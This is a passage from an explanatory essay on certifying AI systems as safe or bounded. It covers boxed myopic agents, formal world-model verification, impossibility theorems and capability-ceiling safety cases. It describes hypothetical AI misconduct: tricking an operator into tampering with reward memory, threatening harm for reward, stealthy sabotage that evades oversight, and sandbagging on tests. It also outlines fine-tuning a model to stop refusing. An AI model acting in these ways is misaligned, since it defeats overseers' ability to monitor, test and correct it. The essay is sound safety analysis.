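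This argument assumes that the AI understands its situation correctly. It might instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the AI's experience as well as the correct one does.

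Cohen and colleagues make the harmful belief less likely by penalizing theories that need a lot of memory to predict events during a session. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory gets an initial weight proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With β = 0.5, a theory that needs ten more units than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. A theory in which the AI's replies affect its reward through outside events should take more memory than one in which only the room matters, because it has to include those events during the session, while the other doesn't need to include the outside world until the session ends. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1.

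The result rests on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No information leaves the room while the door is shut | The proposed room blocks only the known ways that information can travel |
| Nobody has tampered with the computer | The operator sits next to it, and the AI may try to influence the operator |
| The AI's theories include the true one | The AI has to simulate the whole world, so nobody can build it as described |
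| Harmful theories that predict accurately need more memory than the true one | The evidence is that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments |

The guarantee also holds only in the limit, after an unspecified amount of experience. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI would be safe sooner, because it could learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, also makes only informal claims about the period before the guarantee applies. This is a serious weakness for a six-month certificate.

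Even an unambitious AI could give bad advice, because it is rewarded for convincing the operator rather than for being right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since people can discover the errors and adjust the system. They suggest asking the AI in a later session for the best argument against a new proposal, so that operators become better judges. This is a fair answer to the danger of an AI taking over the world, but it is less reassuring to a company that has already acted on a convincing but mistaken plan for its reserves.

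Cohen and colleagues are more concerned that the AI might threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. They argue that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, since the AI can act outside only through the operator. This defence depends on the operator recognising the threat, so it fails if the AI has persuaded the operator to do something without realising it is harmful.

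The sealed room limits what the AI can do, and an auditor could inspect it without knowing the AI's goals. Once the door opens, that limit ends and the operator relies on the AI having had no reason to plan harm. The boxed myopic agent therefore combines alignment and limitation, as an agent with an impact penalty does. The AI in the proof cares only about the current session because its algorithm defines it that way. If developers trained a neural network in such a room, an issuer would have to show that the network had learned to care only about the current session.

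## Proof against a model of the world

A verified containment layer limits which actions leave the software, but its proof doesn't cover the effects of those actions. To prove that no permitted payment ruins the company, an engineer would also need a mathematical model of the company, its bank and its suppliers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building such models to give advanced AI systems quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world. This would be the most ambitious kind of certificate considered so far.

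Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

### World model, specification and verifier

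A guaranteed safe system comes with three things besides the AI, which can itself remain a black box. A world model formally describes how actions lead to outcomes. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally a proof that anyone can check.

The world model has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Some events have known probabilities, such as a cloudy day at a solar farm. Nobody can give a reliable probability for others, such as what a hostile trader will do, so the model lists the possibilities and the verifier has to check every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the second way, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be an AGI.

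They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | Some middle levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models verified against the laws of physics | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
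| Specification (0–7) | None | 2: written rules that a black-box AI interprets; 3: formal rules for a few simple properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: automated attempts to provoke failures; 8: a search that shows how much remains unchecked | A proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

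A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 9, the proof may be too long for anyone to read, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. Different parts of one system can have world models at different levels, so engineers might model a sensor rigorously and the system's users much more loosely.

### A battery that must not run flat

Suppose an AI decides when a 100 kWh battery charges from the electricity grid and when it discharges. The battery wears out quickly if its charge falls below 10 kWh or rises above 90. The engineers describe each quarter of an hour with this world model:

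$$E_{t+1} = E_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |u_t| \le 10, \qquad |w_t| \le 3$$

Here *E* is the charge in kWh, *u* is the amount the AI adds or removes, and *w* is the amount the grid adds or removes automatically to keep its frequency steady. The model gives only a range for *w*, without probabilities. The specification is that *E* always stays between 10 and 90.

The engineers put a simple program between the AI and the battery. It accepts the AI's request only if *E* + *u* is between 13 and 87, and otherwise substitutes the nearest value that meets this condition. The proof takes three steps.

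1. If the charge is between 10 and 90 now, it is at most 3 kWh outside the range from 13 to 87. The battery can move 10 kWh in a quarter of an hour, so the program can always find an acceptable value.
2. After that value takes effect, the grid can shift the charge by at most 3 kWh. The charge therefore ends between 10 and 90.
3. The same reasoning applies to the next quarter of an hour, and to every one after it. A battery that starts within its limits stays within them, whatever the AI requests.

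The proof is correct, but the battery can still run too low. If a fault on the grid draws 5 kWh instead of 3, the charge can fall to 8 kWh. If the sensor reads 4 kWh too high, the charge can fall to 6 kWh. The specification may also be too narrow. Ten thousand batteries with this software might all charge in the cheapest hour of the night and overload a power line, even though each stayed within its limits.

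Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A six-month certificate for the battery covers about 17,500 steps. If the model has a one in a million chance of being wrong at each step, the chance of a breach could be as high as 1.7%. To meet the payment agent's standard of less than 1 in 10,000, the chance of error per step would have to be below about 1 in 175 million. To show this at 95% confidence from records alone, an issuer would need about 15,000 years of records without an exception.

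Engineering can provide better evidence than records. For example, a fuse that prevents the grid from drawing more than 3 kWh would justify the model's range for *w* far more convincingly than past data could. The proof is still valuable because it rules out the AI's behaviour as a cause of a breach, so the issuer is left to assess the fuses and sensors.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million behind a programme to develop this approach. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. People would audit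 the world models, and a formally verified program would check the proofs.

Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one valuable domain, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, running clinical trials or allocating capacity in mobile networks. Success might persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple thought they could agree to this if the full research programme would take less than 15 years and provide more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value along the way.

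The plan has changed since then. In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to give a team £18 million for the machine-learning work. Dalrymple's reason, given in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

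Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software. It will end in late 2027, and much of its reported work so far is groundwork. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. A supply-chain team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry, modelled their processes and is now working with companies to test possible uses. ARIA is still accepting proposals on verified security from new teams and reviews applications every quarter.

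Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because a programming language defines what a program does much more exactly than any model defines what a grid does. There is also evidence that proofs help. In HACMS, an earlier American military programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

The power grid is a harder case, and Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to find an explicit proof that a neural network keeps it stable. One alternative is to train a second network to represent a quantity that always falls as the grid returns to a stable state. Such a quantity is hard to find but much easier to check. Another option is to verify the AI in combination with a monitor and a simple backup controller. The battery's engineers did roughly this, so they didn't have to prove anything about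 the AI.

### Is the world too complicated?

The most obvious objection is that an economy has billions of numbers to track, many of them unpredictable, rather than the one needed for a battery. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. An AI can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough for it to work, so an accurate enough model must be possible. Finally, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

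The reply about uncertainty is right, but the guarantee may become too weak to use. The reply about dangerous plans is less convincing, because causing harm can require much less knowledge than ruling it out. A thief needs to find only one employee who will reveal a password, but the company needs a model that covers every employee. The final reply is true but leaves out how much the assumptions differ. The bank's cap on the payment agent depends on a few facts about the bank's software, while a proof that the agent never harms the company depends on facts about everyone it deals with.

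Better physics would not remove the problem either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proposed remedy is to extend the proofs to the hardware, starting with simple sensors and chips that reveal any tampering.

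Specifications are also hard to write, because "harm" has no agreed definition and a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable AI optimizes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches also need to state formally what the AI should do, and that AI could help find flaws in proposed specifications. They recommend starting with tasks that need only simple specifications, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. Both specifications limit what a machine can do, so the easiest early uses of the method are certificates of boundedness.

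The effort needed to write proofs used to be a strong practical objection, but that objection has weakened. Moon and Varshney had AI models write most of the proofs for their containment layer, and Ammann, in a revised plan, expects AI agents to do such work on a much larger scale. Making proofs easier to write doesn't make their assumptions more accurate, though. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

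### What no certifier can do

Even a perfect world model would not make it possible to build a certifier that works for every AI system. The reason goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a program *H* could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs *H* on its own code, then runs forever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. *H* would be wrong about this program, so *H* cannot exist.

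The same limit applies to safety. Suppose a certifier could tell whether any program will ever make a forbidden payment.

1. Take any program whose stopping is in question.
2. Write a new program that first runs the old one in isolation, so that it can't make any payments.
3. If the old program stops, have the new one make a forbidden payment.
4. Give the new program to the certifier. It will make the payment if and only if the old program stops, so the certifier's answer reveals whether the old program stops.

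The certifier would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that, more generally, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Rice's theorem rules out only a certifier that works for every program, and the battery's program has a three-step proof. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. His example of a target that people can specify explicitly is an agent limited to approved actions. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to how a program is written, so an auditor can check that the program's text contains no instruction to contact the bank.

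### Soundness, completeness and tractability

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no certifier of alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable at once, though any two of these properties are easy to combine. A sound certifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one has a running time that doesn't grow too fast with the size of the system.

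| Certifier | Sound | Complete | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approves every system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks every case, however long it takes | Yes | Yes | No |

A certifier that rejects every system never approves a dangerous one, but a certifier also has to approve enough safe systems to be worth consulting.

One of Agarwal's two reasons for the trilemma is that verification is computationally hard. Verifying even simple properties of a standard neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. This is the relevant limit for today's language models, because Turing's and Rice's results strictly apply only to programs with unlimited memory.

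The other reason is a lack of information. Agarwal's example is a program that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The program counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two numbers, but only the first is aligned. A certifier that doesn't test an input in this gap can't tell them apart, and any finite set of tests misses some such gap.

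This second argument applies only to certifiers that learn about a system by testing it. An auditor who could read the program would see the threshold and could settle the question. Agarwal's definitions give the certifier access to the system's parameters, but in the proof it uses only the outputs. The argument is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't prevent an auditor from verifying ordinary software by reading its code. It still matters for large neural networks because nobody yet understands most of what their parameters do.

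Agarwal also trained a small network to give outputs of at least 0.5 throughout a square region, then checked it with a fast, sound verifier. The verifier confirmed the property for up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for 64% or more. It isn't clear whether the property held in those larger areas, since the network was only 95% accurate and may have violated it in places.

### Systems that change themselves

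If an AI can rewrite itself, a certificate issued for one version may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that certification can persist only for systems that no longer change in meaningful ways. Such a system can still rewrite its code, as long as it computes the same outputs from the same inputs.

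The argument applies Rice's theorem to a new property, that of a program whose safety status stays the same after it modifies itself. If some programs have this property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide which is which. But an issuer deciding whether to extend a certificate already knows that the present version is safe, which can make the question much easier. In one of Gumbau Mezquita's own examples, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification makes it answer only when the input is zero. A safe program therefore always becomes unsafe. The undecidable question in this example is whether the program was safe to begin with.

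*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument that avoids this gap. It considers AI systems that each simulate some other program and switch to a different goal if that program stops. An algorithm that could tell which of these systems will keep their goals forever would again solve Turing's problem, so no algorithm can certify in advance every system that can modify itself without restriction.

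A system can still keep its certificate while it changes. Suppose the payment agent rewrites its method for matching invoices every night but has no access to the bank's software. It behaves differently each day, but the €20,000 cap still applies. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the impossibility result need not apply when a system can make only changes from a fixed set, though such a system loses some of its ability to improve itself.

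An issuer could also certify each new version separately. If this took an hour, the agent would have to stop work for that hour or run uncertified. Another advanced AI would check the changes faster, but if that AI can also modify itself, someone has to certify its future versions too.

### Ways around the impossibility results

An issuer can avoid these results by proving a weaker claim, such as one that covers only a finite number of steps. It may be undecidable whether a program will ever break a limit, but a computer could in principle check whether it can do so within 10,000 steps by trying every sequence of inputs, provided there are finitely many possible inputs at each step. In practice there may be far too many sequences to try, as in chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions.

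A long task can also be split into short stretches with a check after each. Li and colleagues calculate how long the stretches can be. If each unit of work is correct with a probability of at least *p*, and the chance that a whole stretch is correct must be at least τ, the maximum length is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, a check is due after at most 13 units. A certificate would need much stricter values. If each unit were correct 99.99% of the time and each stretch had to be correct 99% of the time, a check would be due after at most 100 units.

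Another way is to restrict the class of systems. The argument about forbidden payments depends on a program that can run any other program before it pays. Software that only adds up the day's payments and compares the total with €20,000 can't do this, and is easy to verify. Engineers can build the safety-critical part of a system from such software.

A certifier can also withhold approval when it can't complete a proof, even if the system is safe. Dafny, the language that Moon and Varshney used, works this way. This sacrifices completeness, but an issuer seldom needs to approve every safe system, since the engineers can simplify the design and try again.

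Finally, an issuer can accept a small chance of being wrong. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe a statistical method for estimating which outputs a user can get from a model within a fixed number of exchanges. The evaluator sorts the possible outputs into *Q* groups, runs many conversations with randomly chosen interventions, and records which groups appear. The number of conversations, *J*, must satisfy

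$$J \ge \max\left(Q,\; \frac{\ln(\delta/Q)}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

The sample will then have at least a 1 − δ probability of including every group that has at least an ε chance of appearing in a single conversation. For 20 groups, an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, the evaluator needs 597 conversations. The evaluator can calculate this number without knowing how the model works.

In a test by Amo Alonso and Pavone, users tried to control how formally a small model, Gemma3-4B, wrote. After five exchanges, the levels of formality that users could reach from at least 90% of starting prompts covered barely half of the range. The researchers describe the rest as certified unreachable, at 95% confidence.

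That description is too strong for a certificate of boundedness. A level of formality that users could reach from 80% of starting prompts would count as unreachable, because the threshold is 90%. This makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether users can reliably steer a model, but an issuer who wants to rule out a dangerous output needs to know whether *any* starting prompt leads to it.

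If one conversation in a million produces a dangerous output, a sample of 597 will miss it more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and may find in an afternoon an output that random sampling would almost never produce. The estimate also covers only the number of exchanges tested, so a test of five exchanges doesn't show what might happen in a sixth.

### Why limits are easier to certify than alignment

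Each of these compromises weakens a certificate of boundedness less than it would weaken a certificate of alignment. A restricted class is often enough for a limit, because a small program outside the AI can enforce the limit. The battery's limits and the bank's cap work this way. Alignment is a property of the AI's own behaviour, so no small external program can establish it.

Refusing to act is also more compatible with limits than with alignment. If the containment layer is unsure about a payment, it can refuse, and the supplier waits until a clerk looks at the invoice. An agent that never pays anyone stays within every spending limit, but it isn't aligned with a company that wants its bills paid.

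The specification is simpler too. "No more than €20,000 a day" is a formal rule for a single property, at level 3 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. A complete specification of alignment would be at level 7 because it would have to cover everything people might want. A spending limit also suits a finite horizon because a breach happens at a definite moment. Misalignment can be harder to date, since an agent might serve its users well for years while pursuing a goal that leads to harm later.

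These advantages disappear when a limit covers an action's effects outside the system, such as what the finance director does after reading the payment agent's email. A cap on the agent's own payments is provable, but it is weaker than a limit on all the money that leaves the company.

A system can also easily leave the restricted class by accident. If the payment agent gains a tool that runs any code it writes, it can simulate arbitrary programs, and the impossibility results apply to it again. The bank's cap would still hold, but a claim such as "the agent never copies customer records" would need a separate barrier.

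Limits on a model's own abilities are the hardest to certify. Suppose an issuer wants to certify that a model cannot design a dangerous pathogen. This claim is about the network's own behaviour on every possible prompt, so a filter on the model's outputs would not establish it. Proving it therefore involves the same difficulties of computation and information as proving alignment.

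## A ceiling argued from test results

Nobody can yet prove that a large network lacks an ability, so developers argue from test results instead. They try to establish a capability ceiling, an upper limit on how well a model can perform some kind of task when testers do their best to draw out its abilities. They then make an inability argument, which uses the ceiling to conclude that the model couldn't cause a certain harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability argument in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

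The argument takes the form of a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the payment agent's model can't break into the bank's computers". The evidence might be a record of failed attempts on a test system. The argument is the reason to expect that a model that failed there would also fail at the real bank.

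### Two necessary abilities

Google DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This is a claim of boundedness. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness.
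2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth means acting without the overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing relevant facts about oneself and one's surroundings, such as how the developers monitor the model, and being able to use them. If *H* stands for severe harm, *S* for stealth and *A* for awareness, the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

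The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false. To support the first premise, Google DeepMind cited earlier writing on AI risk and drew a comparison with human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies. For the second, it relied on the model's results in five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

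Testing for two abilities can provide a margin of safety, because the conclusion holds even if one set of tests is misleading, but the margin is smaller if the same cause could mislead both. Suppose each set has a one in ten chance of missing an ability that the model has. If the errors are independent, both sets will miss one time in a hundred. But a model that deliberately did badly on one set would probably do badly on the other too, which would bring the chance that both miss closer to one in ten.

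### The external review

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. They found that the case left several essential parts of a certificate vague.

| Part | What the safety case stated | What it left open |
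|---|---|---|
| Bounded quantity | Severe harm | How many deaths, or how much money |
| System | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whether this included tools, memory and other software around the model |
| Setting | Internal deployment | Whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Duration | The near future, including immediate successors within four months | What would make the case invalid sooner |

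The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves. They chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

They also wrote their own description of a realistic deployment, with eleven components ranging from the people who assign the work to the software that logs what the agent does. The tests covered only the language model. But a user's instructions might reveal how the company monitors the agent, and stored notes might let the agent learn over several weeks what it couldn't work out in a single session.

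The case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to add them, so it was hard to justify how long the case would hold. A model that plans well and understands its situation is more useful to customers, but it may also be better at evading oversight.

The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, publishing its tests and listing many of the case's weaknesses. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too harsh for a research paper but is the right standard for a certificate.

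### Severe harm without great stealth

The reviewers most directly challenged the first premise. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change, and it got past the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide anything.

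Google DeepMind inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm without it. But if a person can cause billions of dollars of damage by accident, an AI with the same access might cause as much on purpose with little stealth.

Knight Capital is the weaker example, since its loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both failures were accidents, so they show that oversight sometimes fails, but not that a saboteur could rely on it to fail. Still, one counterexample refutes a claim that great stealth is *necessary*. A misaligned AI could also make many harmful changes that each looked like an honest mistake. Google DeepMind had itself noted that AI agents may act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm and face weaker oversight.

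### A robot maker tries to reuse the case

An August 2026 follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tests whether a customer could build on Google DeepMind's case. Its example is RobotCorp, a hypothetical company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp's chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

The case was a poor fit for RobotCorp, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. It also assumed the oversight that Google DeepMind has in its own offices, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The follow-up suggests that the case was arguably a control case all along, one that relied on safeguards around the model as well as on the model's inability.

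The researchers therefore based RobotCorp's case mainly on its own controls, such as monitoring the agent's code and designing robots to withstand harmful code that gets through. They kept the inability argument as a supporting branch but found "a strong case for removing" it. Many objections that would have defeated an inability argument alone mattered less because the case relied mainly on the controls. The researchers still didn't think RobotCorp was ready to deploy the agent, so they changed the decision to whether the company should invest in developing the controls further.

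They expect inability arguments to stop being viable for the most capable systems, and point to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. They also think an inability case that assumes nothing about oversight would be very useful to customers. RobotCorp could rely on such a case wherever it used the model, whereas it has to design and justify its controls for each setting.

### Why failure proves less than success

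If the payment agent's model breaks into a test bank once, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought out the most it can do (weak elicitation), because they used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. In Song and colleagues' Gridworld experiment, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut an agent's measured influence almost twentyfold. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which is often called sandbagging. Test results therefore put a lower limit on a model's ability, not the upper limit a certificate needs.

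This is why *Lessons from External Review* separated two claims about Gemini. It judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model didn't reliably show the two abilities in these tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. Google DeepMind had compared the model's stealth with that of only a few people, and in two of the five tests the comparison pointed to the opposite conclusion. Tests of stealth will also work only for a limited time, because a model with enough stealth could hide it from the testers.

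Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, develop a theory from the observation that an AI can conceal an ability but can't fake one. In one of their examples, a designer tests an AI and then decides which actions to permit. The best action depends on the circumstances, θ. If the AI takes action *a*, the designer's payoff and the AI's payoff are

$$-(a-\theta)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -(a-\theta-b)^2$$

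The bias, *b*, measures how far the AI's preferred action is from the designer's. The designer doesn't know the bias or which actions the AI can take.

If more capable AIs are less biased, testing lets the designer do as well as if they had known the AI's ability and bias from the start. The designer can give more freedom to AIs that demonstrate more ability, and badly biased AIs can't pass the tests needed to earn it. If more capable AIs are *more* biased, the designer would want to restrict them more tightly, so a capable AI gains by pretending to be weak. The designer's best policy is then to permit the same actions whatever the test results.

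Tests for a capability ceiling resemble the second situation, because a low score earns permission to deploy. The theory is highly simplified, and nobody knows whether bias rises with ability in real AI systems. But the bank's cap and list of payees already restrict the payment agent to a fixed set of actions, and neither depends on the agent taking a test honestly.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose testers give the payment agent's model 300 chances to break into a copy of the bank's system, and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

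$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If the true rate were above 1%, the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. For large samples, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after *n* failures and no successes is about 3/*n*.

| Failures without a success | 95% upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
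| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Small samples rule out very little. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for independent checks of the main claim in ten alignment papers and found none. The upper limit on the share of such papers with an independent check was still 27.8%, calculated with a slightly different formula from the one above.

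At the other extreme, commercial aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this from records alone would take about 340,000 years of flying without a catastrophe. Navaie doubts that anyone can yet set a meaningful figure of this kind for AI. The Gemini reviewers cite the same order of magnitude for systems that could cause severe harm, and note that no known method can demonstrate such a rate through black-box testing alone.

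Even a 1% limit on the chance of success per attempt is weak if someone can keep trying. A person who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the certificate covers. If the 300 attempts were 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, they would sample only ten tasks, and the model might still be able to do up to 26% of similar tasks. The Gemini reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern, so they counted only about three distinct tests. A model that failed all three might still pass up to 63% of comparable tests.

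Second, the model has to be trying. Suppose it makes a real effort in only a fraction *e* of the trials and fails on purpose in the rest. The 300 failures then limit the product of *e* and *p*, so

$$p \le \frac{0.01}{e}$$

If the model tries one time in ten, its true chance of success could be as high as 10%. If it never tries, the test puts no upper limit on that chance, and running more trials won't help.

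### Testing the maximum

Testers can address both explanations for failure by training the model to succeed. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it, so the released version's refusals were a poor guide to the harm it could do.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took the role of an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in two dangerous fields and compared it with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for High capability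 in both.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Specialist questions, with web browsing | 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with a command line and web browsing |
| Effect | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | At most a slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
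| Remaining weakness | Worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No successes in simulated networks without hints |

The researchers tried other ways to improve the model's hacking, such as training it on a stronger model's solutions, but none added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped more. They estimated that to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles, the model would need 367 attempts at each. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

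OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model hadn't reached High capability in either field. OpenAI then released it.

This is much better evidence of a ceiling than failures by a model that refuses to help. It also makes deliberate underperformance harder, because the training rewards every success. But training can only reinforce successes that occur, so there would be nothing to reward if the model never tried.

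The ceiling also depends on how hard OpenAI tried to raise the model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. They also didn't retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, which might have raised its abilities further. And people can now apply methods to gpt-oss that nobody had in 2025. An issuer could let a certificate for an open-weight model expire, but nobody could withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

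OpenAI's decision relied partly on a comparison with other open-weight models, which already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning could mislead companies if they use it repeatedly, because each new model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last while the increases add up to a dangerous level.

### Abilities that developers cannot rule out

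OpenAI's High capability threshold covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A developer that can't show a model is below such a threshold can treat the model as if it were above.

OpenAI did this in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make such weapons.

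This approach reverses the burden of proof. The developer doesn't have to find a dangerous ability before adding safeguards, so weak elicitation is less likely to leave a dangerous model unprotected. But the claim of safety then rests on the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, rather than on the model's inability to cause harm. An issuer would have to certify the service built around the model rather than the model itself. That certificate would offer no protection if someone stole the weights, and it would be useless for an open-weight model.

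Google uses alert thresholds to leave a margin before a model reaches a critical level of capability. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that later models won't reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests. That assumption is safe only if models improve by less than the margin between tests.

### Time horizons

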